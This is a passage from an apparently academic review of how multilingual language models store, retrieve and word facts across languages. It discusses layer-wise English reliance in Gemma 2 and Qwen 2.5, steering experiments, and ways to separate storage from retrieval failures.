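A shared middle stage with a late switch may describe smaller models better than larger ones. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. At intervals through the layers, they compared the probabilities of the answer options in the question's language and in English. In the smaller models, English dominated the middle layers. In larger ones, the question's language was more prominent, and in Gemma 2 27B it was more probable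 than English from layer 22 onwards.

Models tended to answer less accurately and less consistently in languages for which their middle layers relied less on English, but this relationship weakened as model size increased. For Qwen 2.5 on the reading test Belebele, the correlation between lower reliance on English and consistency was −0.4 at 3 billion parameters, −0.2 at 7 billion and 0.0 at 32 billion. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve information separately in each language.

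The measure may create some of the correlation. If an answer has almost the same spelling in Spanish and English, its two versions will have similar probabilities whether or not the model relies on English. The model will then appear to use the common space more for languages that share many spellings with English, and its answers in those languages may be consistent with its English answers for other reasons.

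Changing a model's internal states gives better evidence. When Lim and colleagues shifted these states towards those for English questions, the smaller models became more accurate and more consistent with their English answers. Shifting the states in the opposite direction made these models worse. The method had less effect on larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B it sometimes increased consistency but lowered accuracy, so making a large model behave as if the question were in English can evidently discard something useful.

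Ai and colleagues tried a similar intervention, copying the activity of selected neurons from an English statement into the same statement with a foreign name. This made the smaller Llama model and the larger XLM-R model more consistent, but not the larger Llama or the smaller XLM-R. Model size alone therefore does not determine whether this kind of correction works.

### Storage, retrieval or wording

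According to *PolyFact* (2026), earlier work on fully trained models found two kinds of failure. The model may fail to convert the question into a representation shared by all languages, or fail to convert the result into words of the target language. Both explanations depend on the model having one copy of the fact that every language could use. The training experiments raise another possibility, that a fact learned in one language never becomes part of a shared store.

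Shared tokens can affect all three stages. They affect storage, because the two copies of English differed only in their tokens. They affect retrieval, because supplying a name in its original spelling recovers some answers without new training. They also affect wording, because an answer spelled the same in both languages needs no conversion. A high correlation between vocabulary overlap and agreement does not identify which of these effects is responsible.

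The same is true of script, because an edit that fails to carry over to another script does not prove that the fact is stored separately. The very limited transfer that Oji and colleagues found from English to Persian could arise at any stage. Geography is easier to place because it should mainly affect storage, by changing which facts appear in both languages and how informative language identity is. It has no obvious influence on the final wording.

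Questions with a year as the answer can help separate the stages. Most languages write years with the same digits, so failures on these questions cannot come from translating the answer. If the question also gives the subject's name in its original spelling, an unfamiliar name is an unlikely cause, which leaves storage and the remaining steps of retrieval. The small models of Blum and colleagues meet both conditions, so their failures show that a model can fail to transfer a fact even when spelling and translation pose no difficulty.

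Prompts are a further check on facts that remain missing. Diskind and colleagues used prompts to improve recall, and these can only have helped with retrieval or wording. If the model easily recalls a fact in the source language but still can't produce it under many such prompts, separate storage is more likely, though the model may still lack the right cue.

All of these tests are harder to interpret in languages with less text, where answers vary more and a single wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes inconsistency shifting to harder tasks and rarer facts as models improve. For a rare fact, the name may be unfamiliar in the target language, the answer may have no common spelling there, and the model may have read the fact in only one language. Researchers who test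 only well-known facts will probably underestimate how often a strong model fails at each stage.
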